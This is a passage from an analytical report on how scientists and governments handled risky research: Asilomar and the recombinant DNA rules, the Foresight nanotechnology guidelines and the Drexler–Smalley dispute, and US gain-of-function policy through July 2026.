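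Two weeks later the council set up a citizen review board and halted the more hazardous experiments for three months, which it later extended to six. The board, whose members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist, visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research.

The board reported in January 1977 that such decisions shouldn't be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Yet its recommendations were fairly close to what that establishment had written. The board asked for extra safeguards, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers, and the resulting city ordinance enforced the NIH guidelines, banned P4 research and created a local oversight committee. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city now forbade research the NIH would have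 allowed. But the laypeople on the board had studied the subject for months and let most of the work go ahead.

Congress considered going further. A 1977 resolution proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. A bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have created an 11-member commission, mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, none of which became law.

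Berg, who spent much of this period lobbying against the bills, later gave a cynical explanation for their failure. He said politicians lost interest once Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded in 1976, sold its first shares and everybody saw that there was money in the technology. The dates don't fit very well, because Genentech went public in October 1980, about two years after the bills had lost momentum. Expectations of commercial success may have mattered before then, but Distillations gives more weight to scientists' opposition and to the absence of accidents. By February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm.

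The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by January 1980 it had moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. The epidemics people had feared did not happen.

If the danger had been real, the precautions might not have been enough. The geneticist George Church told Grace that some of the supposedly crippled *E. coli* could live on nutrients from the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers and intestines. Grace also illustrates why moderate precautions may not help much, using the example of a dangerous organism that would escape about once a month. Procedures that halve the chance of escape would prevent half the harm if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month.

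### Who complied, and why

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether Asilomar resembled its own efforts. She concluded that everyone had observed the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it, mainly because of informal social pressure. Her evidence, like Berg and Singer's, consists largely of participants' recollections. The moratorium also lasted only about seven months and covered few types of experiment, so complying wasn't especially difficult.

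The NIH made compliance with the later guidelines a condition of its funding, which Baltimore put at more than 90% of research funding at the time, and some private funders also required it. Nobody had formally attached such conditions to the moratorium. But on the day of the July 1974 press conference, the NIH director promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations, and researchers who depended on NIH funding would have noticed.

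Private companies are a better test, because the guidelines didn't bind them. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed, and Berg thought that firms complied more strictly than almost any university. Companies had laboratories in populated areas, he said, and neighbours who learned that a firm was ignoring the rules would have picketed it and shut it down. Firms could also afford better facilities.

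Scheffler, working partly from company and city archives, finds that firms complied less willingly with local rules, which were sometimes stricter than the NIH guidelines. Genentech chose an industrial suburb partly to avoid public demands for regulation. Another Californian firm, Cetus, didn't move when its town passed an ordinance, hoping that nobody would enforce it. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found the company Biogen, feared delays under the Cambridge rules and did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. This suggests that firms behaved well mainly when somebody was watching, though it doesn't show that they broke the NIH guidelines.

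Biogen later decided it preferred strict rules to unpredictable ones. When it approached Cambridge in 1980, it found that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. The company helped negotiate a new one, which passed eight to one in April 1981. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.

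Grace also found two weaknesses in the scientists' judgement. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people recognised the dangers of other researchers' experiments more readily than those of their own. The conference also spent little time on dangers more than five years away, Baltimore said, because participants had enough to do with experiments that were already possible. The new methods had completely surprised him, and he knew of nobody who had predicted them. Asilomar is therefore evidence about acting quickly on a visible hazard, but it provides little evidence about the work Ord had in mind, which is done decades before a danger arrives.

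Recombinant DNA is also only partly an example of work done before the public noticed. The quiet period lasted about three years, from Pollack's call in June 1971 to the press conference in July 1974. Berg's postponement and the Gordon Conference vote happened in that period, and they are the best evidence that a little-known community can restrain itself before anyone else takes an interest. The moratorium ended the quiet period. By the time the detailed rules came, reporters were following the subject and the scientists were openly trying to forestall politicians. Brenner warned at Asilomar that doing nothing would invite legislation, and Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". The prospect of attention seems to have contributed as much to the rules as obscurity did.

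### Whether the scientists earned trust

Berg believed the journalists at Asilomar were important to its success. They could ask questions and join the late-night arguments, which he thought kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". He wrote in 2004 that the scientists' main achievement was to gain the public's trust, because the people with the most to lose from restrictions had raised the alarm themselves. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) similarly describes the conference as a public performance of responsibility, in which scientists announced limits on themselves before outsiders could impose any.

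Berg was less confident at the time. The day after the conference, a front-page Boston Globe headline referred to *The Andromeda Strain*, a popular thriller about a deadly microbe. In 1977 he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out, he declined to say. He may have been satisfied later partly because nothing went wrong. Even so, the press probably did some good, because the reaction would presumably have been worse if reporters had discovered a closed meeting afterwards.

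Critics at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 thought the scientists should have shared decisions, not just been open with journalists. Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's real legacy was scientific self-regulation, which he blames for later distrust, rather than the specific rules. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, complains that the conference focused on physical safety and relied on technical experts to judge it. That left out who would own the technology and how it would affect farming. Governments and civil society groups in poorer countries later raised those issues over genetically modified crops, and some governments banned the crops, according to the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

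Fredrickson lists participants from France, Japan, the Soviet Union and elsewhere, along with the lawyers and reporters, so the Ford School's account is wrong to say that participants came only from the United States and Britain. But nobody on the list worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and Berg selected the guests, so the correction does little to weaken Parthasarathy's argument. On the third day the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter calling for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

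There is also good evidence that the scientists' question differed from the public's. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that Americans often saw recombinant DNA as the beginning of human genetic engineering, one of the two subjects that Baltimore had ruled out. But the Cambridge review board, which was made up of ordinary residents, also set aside the "philosophical issues" as outside its remit. A group may have to keep its question narrow to reach any decision within months. Berg and Baltimore both thought that the conference succeeded because it stuck to science, and they pointed to stem-cell research, where similar attempts had failed because of moral disagreement.

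The claim about long-term distrust is much harder to assess, since public confidence in science has many causes and nobody can know how the next fifty years would have gone after a more inclusive meeting. A small comparison is possible between Cambridge, which had debated gene splicing publicly for months, and neighbouring Somerville, which had not. When another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville in early 1981, 200 residents turned up and the city refused a permit. One alderman said the subject had frightened scientists five years earlier, and asked how they thought people in Somerville felt.

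The following year the Genetics Institute moved to Cambridge. Biogen also applied to expand there, and no residents came to object, even though one of its technicians had poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in June 1982. Public involvement may have reduced opposition, but Cambridge had also lost much of its manufacturing and badly needed the jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he wanted the company to come but would "roast" him at the public hearing.

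## Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 to 2006: a popular book before laboratory results

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who wrote rules for experiments they already knew how to do, the American engineer Eric Drexler and his associates wrote rules for machines that nobody could build. A popular book had made the machines famous more than a decade earlier.

Drexler came to the subject from the movement to settle space. According to the historian Patrick McCray in *California Dreamin'*, he worked as a student for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed orbiting colonies. In 1981 Drexler published a technical paper arguing that engineers who could design proteins could use them to build molecular devices, and then use those devices to build better ones. Five years later he explained the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation*, which also covered artificial intelligence, life extension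 and space travel.

### Assemblers and grey goo

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet. A chemist can change the temperature or add a catalyst, but usually can't pick up one molecule and put it in a particular place. Drexler proposed machines that would use a tiny arm to carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece, let it bond there and go back for another. He called the machines *assemblers* and the process *mechanosynthesis*. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a genetic message specifies. Drexler thought assemblers could work with many more materials, including diamond and metals.

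One assembler would take far too long to make anything large enough to see. In the original proposal, assemblers would therefore copy themselves first, and sixty doublings would turn one machine into about a billion billion. The same repeated doubling led to the fear known as *grey goo*, in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world by feeding on whatever they find.

Drexler raised this danger himself. He explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that he had sketched a worst case because he expected the public to be so taken with benefits such as a cure for cancer that it would ignore the risks. He hadn't expected swarms of nanobugs to dominate the popular idea of nanotechnology, and he regretted giving the scenario a catchy name.

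In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, Drexler replaced swarms of self-copying assemblers with factories that would fit on a desktop. Conveyors would carry parts between fixed machines, which would join small parts into larger ones. A factory could make another factory, but no single machine inside it could copy itself. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a journal article that this design was also simpler and more efficient than self-copying assemblers, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required.

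### A following outside chemistry

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for such technologies. Its early donors included the software entrepreneurs John Walker of Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus. Programmers who had made money when their employers went public often gave a few thousand dollars. Peterson thought people in computing liked the idea of controlling atoms the way they already controlled bits. In 1992, the Association of American Publishers gave *Nanosystems* a prize in computer science rather than in chemistry or engineering.

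Scientists were more divided, and by the early 1990s Drexler drew both praise and scorn from them. McCray attributes the controversy partly to Drexler's publicity and partly to his not doing traditional laboratory research. But other people's experiments were making the general idea of moving atoms look less fanciful. In 1990 two IBM researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell "IBM" with xenon atoms.

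In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated federal research. Its planners had largely ignored Drexler. "Nanotechnology" had come to include most work on structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, such as carbon nanotubes and coatings for stain-resistant trousers. That April Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* about the dangers of self-replicating technologies, including Drexler's. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was also about these dangers.

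### Rules for machines that nobody could build

People around Foresight had talked about safety rules for more than a decade before twelve of them met in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 to draft some. The twelve included Drexler, Peterson, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Ralph Merkle, who had studied molecular machines with computer models. Their precedent was the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which followed from the Asilomar conference. They admired that privately funded researchers had voluntarily submitted plans for review.

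The resulting rules, in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, mostly concerned replicators. Developers were not to make any that could copy themselves in a natural environment. One way to ensure this was to make a replicator depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, much as in Sydney Brenner's biological containment. Another was to broadcast its instructions from outside. If a replicator had to carry its own blueprint, developers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole design, because an error that produced a working mutant might let replicators begin to evolve. Replicating systems should also leave an audit trail, and developers should share the means of making them only with people who had agreed to the rules.

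The participants planned to discuss the draft among themselves and at Foresight meetings before releasing it. According to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), they were still debating whether it was ready when Joy's article appeared. They invited Joy to a workshop in May 2000, took up his suggestion that developers should have to carry insurance, and then published a revised version online. Publicity seems to have hastened the release of a draft they had already written.

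The Guidelines did not make anyone change a plan, because no laboratory could build an assembler, let alone a self-copying one. Paul Berg had postponed an experiment his laboratory was ready to do, but the twelve people at Monterey gave up nothing. The Guidelines are therefore weak evidence that little-known communities set effective norms, however sensible the individual rules were.

There was nothing to monitor informally either. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, hoped that a field with good values would contain many unofficial "regulators" who would notice misconduct that officials missed. This requires people with those values to be in the laboratories. But most of Foresight's supporters came from computing, and chemists were the most likely to do the laboratory work one day.

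Reynolds also made a more modest case for the Guidelines. He wrote that Congress tends to learn about a technology from alarming news stories and then legislate in a hurry. If people had already thought about the subject, their work might help prevent bad laws. That benefit wouldn't depend on any laboratory following the Guidelines.

The drafters wanted organisations that sponsored research to adopt the Guidelines, and imagined that later versions might be enforceable through laboratory certificates, random inspections and legal penalties. By 2006 Jacobstein conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". His history of the document mentions congressional testimony, a National Academy of Sciences workshop and a Senate round table, but no company or laboratory that had adopted it.

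The 2004 edition of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* also stayed centred on self-replication, although it stated that molecular manufacturing needed no self-replicating machines. It was a set of scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, and 12 of the 27 items mention self-replication. In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, a 2009 talk, James Lewis quoted the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's complaint that nearly half the guidelines dealt with something their authors considered unnecessary and uneconomic. Lewis, whose firm maintained Foresight's website, thought that people had recognised accidental grey goo as a red herring by 1988.

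Inertia only partly explained the focus on replicators. Jacobstein noted that a sophisticated group of terrorists might still build them on purpose, and the drafters had to answer the fears that the public actually had. But this focus left less room for other dangers. The 2000 edition didn't mention that people might inhale nanoparticles, although companies could already make materials that posed this hazard. The 2004 edition added it and called for early toxicology studies. Toby Ord's nearsightedness argument predicts this kind of mistake, since the drafters had written detailed rules for a distant technology and overlooked a much closer hazard. Lewis thought the proper comparison with recombinant DNA in 1975 was ordinary nanomaterials, some of which were already on sale. He added that none of the research molecular manufacturing needed over the next decade depended on rules about escaped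 replicators.

### The argument with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley of Rice University shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of federal spending on nanotechnology. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Drexler answered with an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed it.

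Smalley originally objected that, to control a reaction, an assembler would need fingers to hold every atom taking part. The fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to one another. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers.

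Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation but said that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. That didn't really answer Drexler's point about bonds.

Smalley's better objection was that assemblers resembling enzymes would have to work in water, where they couldn't make silicon, steel, copper or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. If they worked without water, Drexler was relying on chemistry that nobody had discovered. Smalley also asked where the enzymes would come from and how a machine would replace damaged ones.

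Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Groups of atoms next to the reaction site would reproduce the useful effects of a solvent. Holding two molecules in the right position would make them collide at the right angle more than a trillion times a second and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemists already made diamond and semiconductors from vapour, without water. He said engineers could handle damage and errors with spare parts and backup systems, as they do in ordinary factories.

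In his final letter, Smalley addressed the main disagreement. He said that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will usually react, but seldom in the way the designer wants, because their atoms have to move along a very particular path. He compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He thought only a very short list of reactions would work reliably, and that controlling more of them would require something like an enzyme, which would bring back the need for a liquid. Drexler had already written that if one reaction failed, designers could choose another, and that suitable reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

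The underlying disagreement between Drexler and Smalley was about how many useful reactions would work this way, and how often each would fail. Drexler had calculations from *Nanosystems*, and Smalley had long experience with real molecules, but neither had experiments on the proposed machines. Smalley went too far when he took Drexler's failure to describe a working method as a silent admission that the idea couldn't work. But it was up to Drexler to show that enough reactions existed, and he hadn't done so in a laboratory.

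Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about the effect of warning people. Smalley feared that talk of dangers would weaken public support for nanotechnology. He said he had spoken to about 700 Houston schoolchildren and read thirty of their essays, nearly half of which assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, and that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash.

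*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that magazine editors helped produce this quarrel by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed positions, which attracted an audience and influenced policy. A chemist who expected mechanosynthesis to work for a few reactions and fail for most would have fitted neither side.

### What Congress paid for

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. An earlier version of the bill had also called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Nelson and Shipbaugh, researchers at RAND, had already suggested something similar in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*. They thought an objective assessment could encourage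 useful research and prevent surprises from abroad.

The final law instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In this process molecules arrange themselves, as water does when it freezes. Manufacturers were already using it, so the answer was obvious. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The association's president mocked the people who complained as bloggers and "denizens of their mom's basements".

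Congress had dropped the study of whether anyone could build self-replicating machines, but it still ordered a study of responsible development, which was to consider such machines, their release into the environment, encryption and defensive technologies. The mention of encryption suggests that the Guidelines may have had some influence, and Merkle had attached a draft of them to his congressional testimony in 1999. But Joy and Crichton had already made replicators famous, so lawmakers might have asked about them anyway.

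The National Research Council committee that studied self-assembly decided to consider molecular manufacturing as well. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), gives some support to each side. Researchers had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, and some proteins worked outside water, which weakened one of Smalley's arguments. But many experiments that moved atoms had produced only weakly bonded structures, stable at very low temperatures.

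The committee was especially concerned about errors. If a machine misplaces one part in a million, a product with a billion parts will have about a thousand defects. Even an error rate of one in a billion would leave one defect on average. A factory would need either extraordinary accuracy or some way to find and correct its mistakes. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reproduced the committee's conclusion that the reliability of such systems was very difficult to predict and that the experiments needed to support a prediction didn't appear to exist. The committee recommended doing such experiments.

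About three years later, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, even for those first experiments. Drexler later (2015), in *Molecular Additive Manufacturing*, described at a Department of Energy workshop nanoscale devices that would move tools as a 3D printer does, with the building blocks arriving in solution. This design was closer to the chemistry Smalley knew than a dry factory with conveyors, although Drexler had already said in 2003 that the first machines would probably work in solution.

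### Why the field stayed small

In his study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tentatively blamed boundary work by chemists, whom the advocates had provoked with early publicity and disparagement. The publicity annoyed chemists who thought their own results deserved the attention more, and some of them wrongly believed it had brought in a lot of money.

Muehlhauser draws a parallel with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2017 only about 250 people had been preserved. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage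 vessels. This history comes from a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser warns that it may be biased.

Nanotechnology and cryonics also overlapped. Drexler's book promoted life extension, and McCray finds that many of the same Californian enthusiasts were interested in nanotechnology, space and cryonics. Chemists may have distrusted nanotechnology partly because of these associations. Cryonics is therefore not a fully independent test.

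The Drexler–Smalley letters are a good example of boundary work, which Gieryn (1983) analysed as a style of rhetoric. Smalley contrasted "real chemistry" with Drexler's "pretend world". Drexler drew his own boundary by citing his journal articles and doctorate and calling Smalley's argument a straw man. But the exclusion with the clearest practical effect came from a trade association, which had commercial reasons to avoid any connection with grey goo. Drexler thought that efforts to escape that connection had led scientists to deny his original ideas. This suggests that his warnings did as much harm to the field's standing as his publicity or manners, though Muehlhauser gives the warnings little weight.

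Muehlhauser mistakenly writes that President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003. Clinton had announced it in January 2000, and the law followed in 2003. The initiative's planners therefore passed over Drexler before Joy's article and the dispute with Smalley, so those episodes didn't start his exclusion, though they may have deepened it.

Muehlhauser is very uncertain about this account. The simpler explanation is that the science didn't convince chemists, and Smalley's history supports it. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991, credited it with starting his career in nanotechnology and thanked Drexler for founding Foresight. The popular book hadn't put him off, but he still thought the chemistry was wrong. However, he also had research funding to protect.

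Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. The physicist Richard Jones, commenting on Keiper's article, estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and he thought the American quarrel was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan. If hostility had been the main obstacle, Drexler's machines should have made more progress there, but in 2009 Lewis still described self-replicating molecular systems as decades away. Jones believed that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from biology, because molecular machines in water work on different principles from miniature gears and conveyors. He added that chemical reactions guided by a scanning tunnelling microscope had proved harder and less useful than expected.

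Scientific doubt is therefore probably the main reason the field stayed small. That doubt doesn't justify removing the feasibility study, because Drexler had asked for an independent review and his critics could have used one to show he was wrong.

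## Gain-of-function research, 2001 to 2026: expert oversight until a pandemic

Drexler's assemblers were hypothetical, but virologists were already altering dangerous viruses, often with US government money, when officials began to ask which experiments were too risky. Until 2020 the debate took place mostly in journals and government committees. COVID-19 turned it into a national political fight, and in July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for the experiments it considers most dangerous.

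### What counts as gain of function

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Most of this work is routine and harmless. The dispute is about the small part in which researchers make a pathogen more contagious or deadlier, usually to learn which natural changes health officials should watch for. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the government's biosecurity advisory board, estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

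Experts disagree about which research belongs in that small part. In 2016 the advisory board reserved the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a wider definition. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) includes any change to a microorganism's traits that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. GAO counted work on a vaccine designed to spread by itself among wild animals under this definition, although the experiments hadn't made Ebola more likely to jump to humans.

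It can also be unclear which virus an altered one should be compared with. One team, which spoke to Undark anonymously, had started with a weakened version of the COVID-19 virus and added mutations already found in nature. The altered virus caused more disease in animals than the weakened version did, but it didn't multiply as well as the original virus. The NIH sent the team's grant proposal for special review, which the researchers thought was unnecessary because their virus couldn't compete with the strains people were already catching.

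### From mousepox to bird flu

Much of the early system relied on advice and voluntary restraint, as the table shows. HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department.

| Step | Who decided | Who had to comply | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox paper, 2001 | The researchers and a journal | Nobody | The full paper |
| Fink report and advisory board, 2004 | A National Research Council committee, then HHS | Nobody, as both only gave advice | The report and the board's recommendations |
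| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | The authors and journals, on the board's advice | Nobody was bound by the advice | Both papers and the board's conclusions |
| Voluntary moratorium, 2012–13 | Leading influenza researchers | The signatories, by their own promise | Open letters |
| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | About 20 people, mostly academics | Nobody | A two-paragraph statement |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | The Obama administration | Federally funded researchers on influenza and certain coronaviruses | The scope and purpose of the pause |
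| Review framework, from 2017 | HHS, through an anonymous panel | Applicants for HHS money | Criteria and short summaries of four projects |

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice, producing a strain that could overcome vaccination. Some specialists feared that terrorists would try something similar with smallpox. The anthrax letters later that year made bioterrorism an urgent concern in Washington. In 2004 a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before being carried out or published. It wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a national board, and the Department of Health and Human Services set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year.

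The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams with NIH funding had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. The board saw the papers only after the experiments were finished, so it could advise only on publication. It first recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details a skilled biologist would need to repeat the work.

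Early in 2012 officials called the board to a meeting in Maryland, where partial publication was no longer an option. The NIH director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publishing the papers in full. The board voted to publish both. Imperiale found the public health argument convincing, but he remembered wondering at the airport afterwards what would happen if something went wrong. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the microbiologist David Relman was among those who dissented because they thought the risk to the public was too high.

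The board had initially gone against the funders' interests, so they didn't simply control it. But at a closed meeting, officials who had funded the experiments helped persuade it to change its mind. This was legal, and perhaps unavoidable because those officials knew the research best, but it was hard to defend once people began to suspect the funders.

Between the board's two recommendations, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work. They extended it to about a year and, when they ended it in January 2013, said that laboratories with US funding should wait until the government had settled its rules. Like Paul Berg in 1971, they gave up experiments they wanted to do, but unlike him, they acted when the controversy was already in the news and governments were considering restrictions. They also wanted time to explain the benefits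 of the research. The halt shows that a small field can organise itself quickly under pressure, but it is weak evidence that a lack of public attention makes researchers more restrained.

### The Cambridge Working Group and the funding pause

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that the experiments were worth the risk. He had noticed that a drug-resistant influenza virus that spread around the world in the late 2000s carried a mutation virologists had already studied. The mutation had crippled a common strain in the laboratory but became an advantage as that strain evolved in the wild. Lipsitch concluded that laboratory findings about fast-changing viruses could be out of date or misleading by the time anyone published them.

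In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and a co-author used data on laboratory infections to argue that each gain-of-function study carried a small but real chance of starting an outbreak, perhaps a pandemic. They also proposed safer ways to get the same information. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, said the alternatives were not good enough and that his work had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Other virologists thought Lipsitch had misread the infection data.

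That July, Lipsitch helped bring about 20 people together in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their timing was lucky. In the weeks before, dozens of federal laboratory workers may have been exposed to anthrax, vials of smallpox virus had turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had shipped a dangerous influenza virus by mistake. The government had also just dismissed the longest-serving members of the advisory board by email. One of them, Arturo Casadevall, remembered reporters phoning during the meeting to ask what was going on.

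Some participants wanted a moratorium, but others thought that too hostile to experiments, so the Cambridge group asked for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed its statement, and hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. Vincent Racaniello, the Columbia virologist behind the rival statement, argued that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. His colleague Dickson Despommier asked whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like".

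A few months later the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. The Cambridge group may have influenced the decision, but the accidents would have been hard for any administration to ignore.

The pause also affected work that officials later judged low-risk. Seema Lakdawala, an influenza researcher, told Undark that in 2017 her university's safety officers brought police to her laboratory to confiscate weakened viruses that they had mistaken for restricted ones. She hired a lawyer after the FBI called. The university says it followed the proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids some experiments she thinks could matter for public health. The new scrutiny thus changed what scientists were willing to do, though not always in the cases that worried Lipsitch.

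### A review panel that few people could see

In 2017 the government lifted the pause and moved the main review earlier, so that HHS would examine the riskiest proposals before funding them. This was better than arguing about finished papers, but HHS kept its reviewers' names secret.

GAO found that by July 2025 the NIH had referred only four projects to the panel. Researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. These outcomes contradict Britschgi's claim in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) that the panel let almost everything through unmodified. Britschgi also objects, more convincingly, that the panel could review only what the funding agencies chose to send it. The low number of referrals might mean that few projects were dangerous or that the NIH was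 interpreting the rules narrowly. HHS published too little for outsiders to tell which.

In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS disclose the expertise of its reviewers and explain how they applied their criteria. HHS hadn't done so by December 2025. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they didn't publish information about their own risk reviews because nobody required them to.

Applicants found the process just as obscure. The anonymous team applied for its grant in February 2022 and spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template. The panel rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

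### COVID-19

Early in 2020 some pathogen researchers privately wondered whether the new virus had come from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute had used NIH money for work on coronaviruses and was only miles from the market linked to many of the first known cases. Collins and Fauci took part in discussions where participants acknowledged the possibility. The public learned of those discussions more than a year later, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In the meantime, a letter in *The Lancet* said that scientists had overwhelmingly concluded that the virus came from wildlife.

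The origin of the pandemic is still unresolved. Most scientists think a natural spillover from animals is more likely, The New Atlantis reports, while several US agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, one said that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. Proof of a laboratory leak wouldn't establish that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, because an unaltered virus can also escape from a laboratory. Specialists still dispute whether the Wuhan experiments counted as gain of function.

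By 2021 the pandemic's origin had become a partisan issue, but tighter rules had support in both parties. The Biden administration issued a stricter policy in May 2024. In a bipartisan vote that September, a Senate committee approved a bill to move funding decisions on this research from the NIH to an independent panel.

The 2024 policy combined two earlier sets of rules and covered many more pathogens. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* says the order wasted hundreds of hours of work by scientists and safety officers. The order also directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and to stop funding research in countries such as China.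 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), it also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies did not cover.

Almost nobody was pleased with the suspension. In July 2025 the NIH listed 40 projects whose funding it was suspending. Many involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and hardly any involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had praised the order, accused NIH staff responsible for virology of sabotaging it by not reporting their own projects. This is an allegation, and a vague definition could also explain the odd list. The science office missed its September deadline by more than ten months.

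### The July 2026 policy

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an experiment counts as dangerous gain of function if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
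- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

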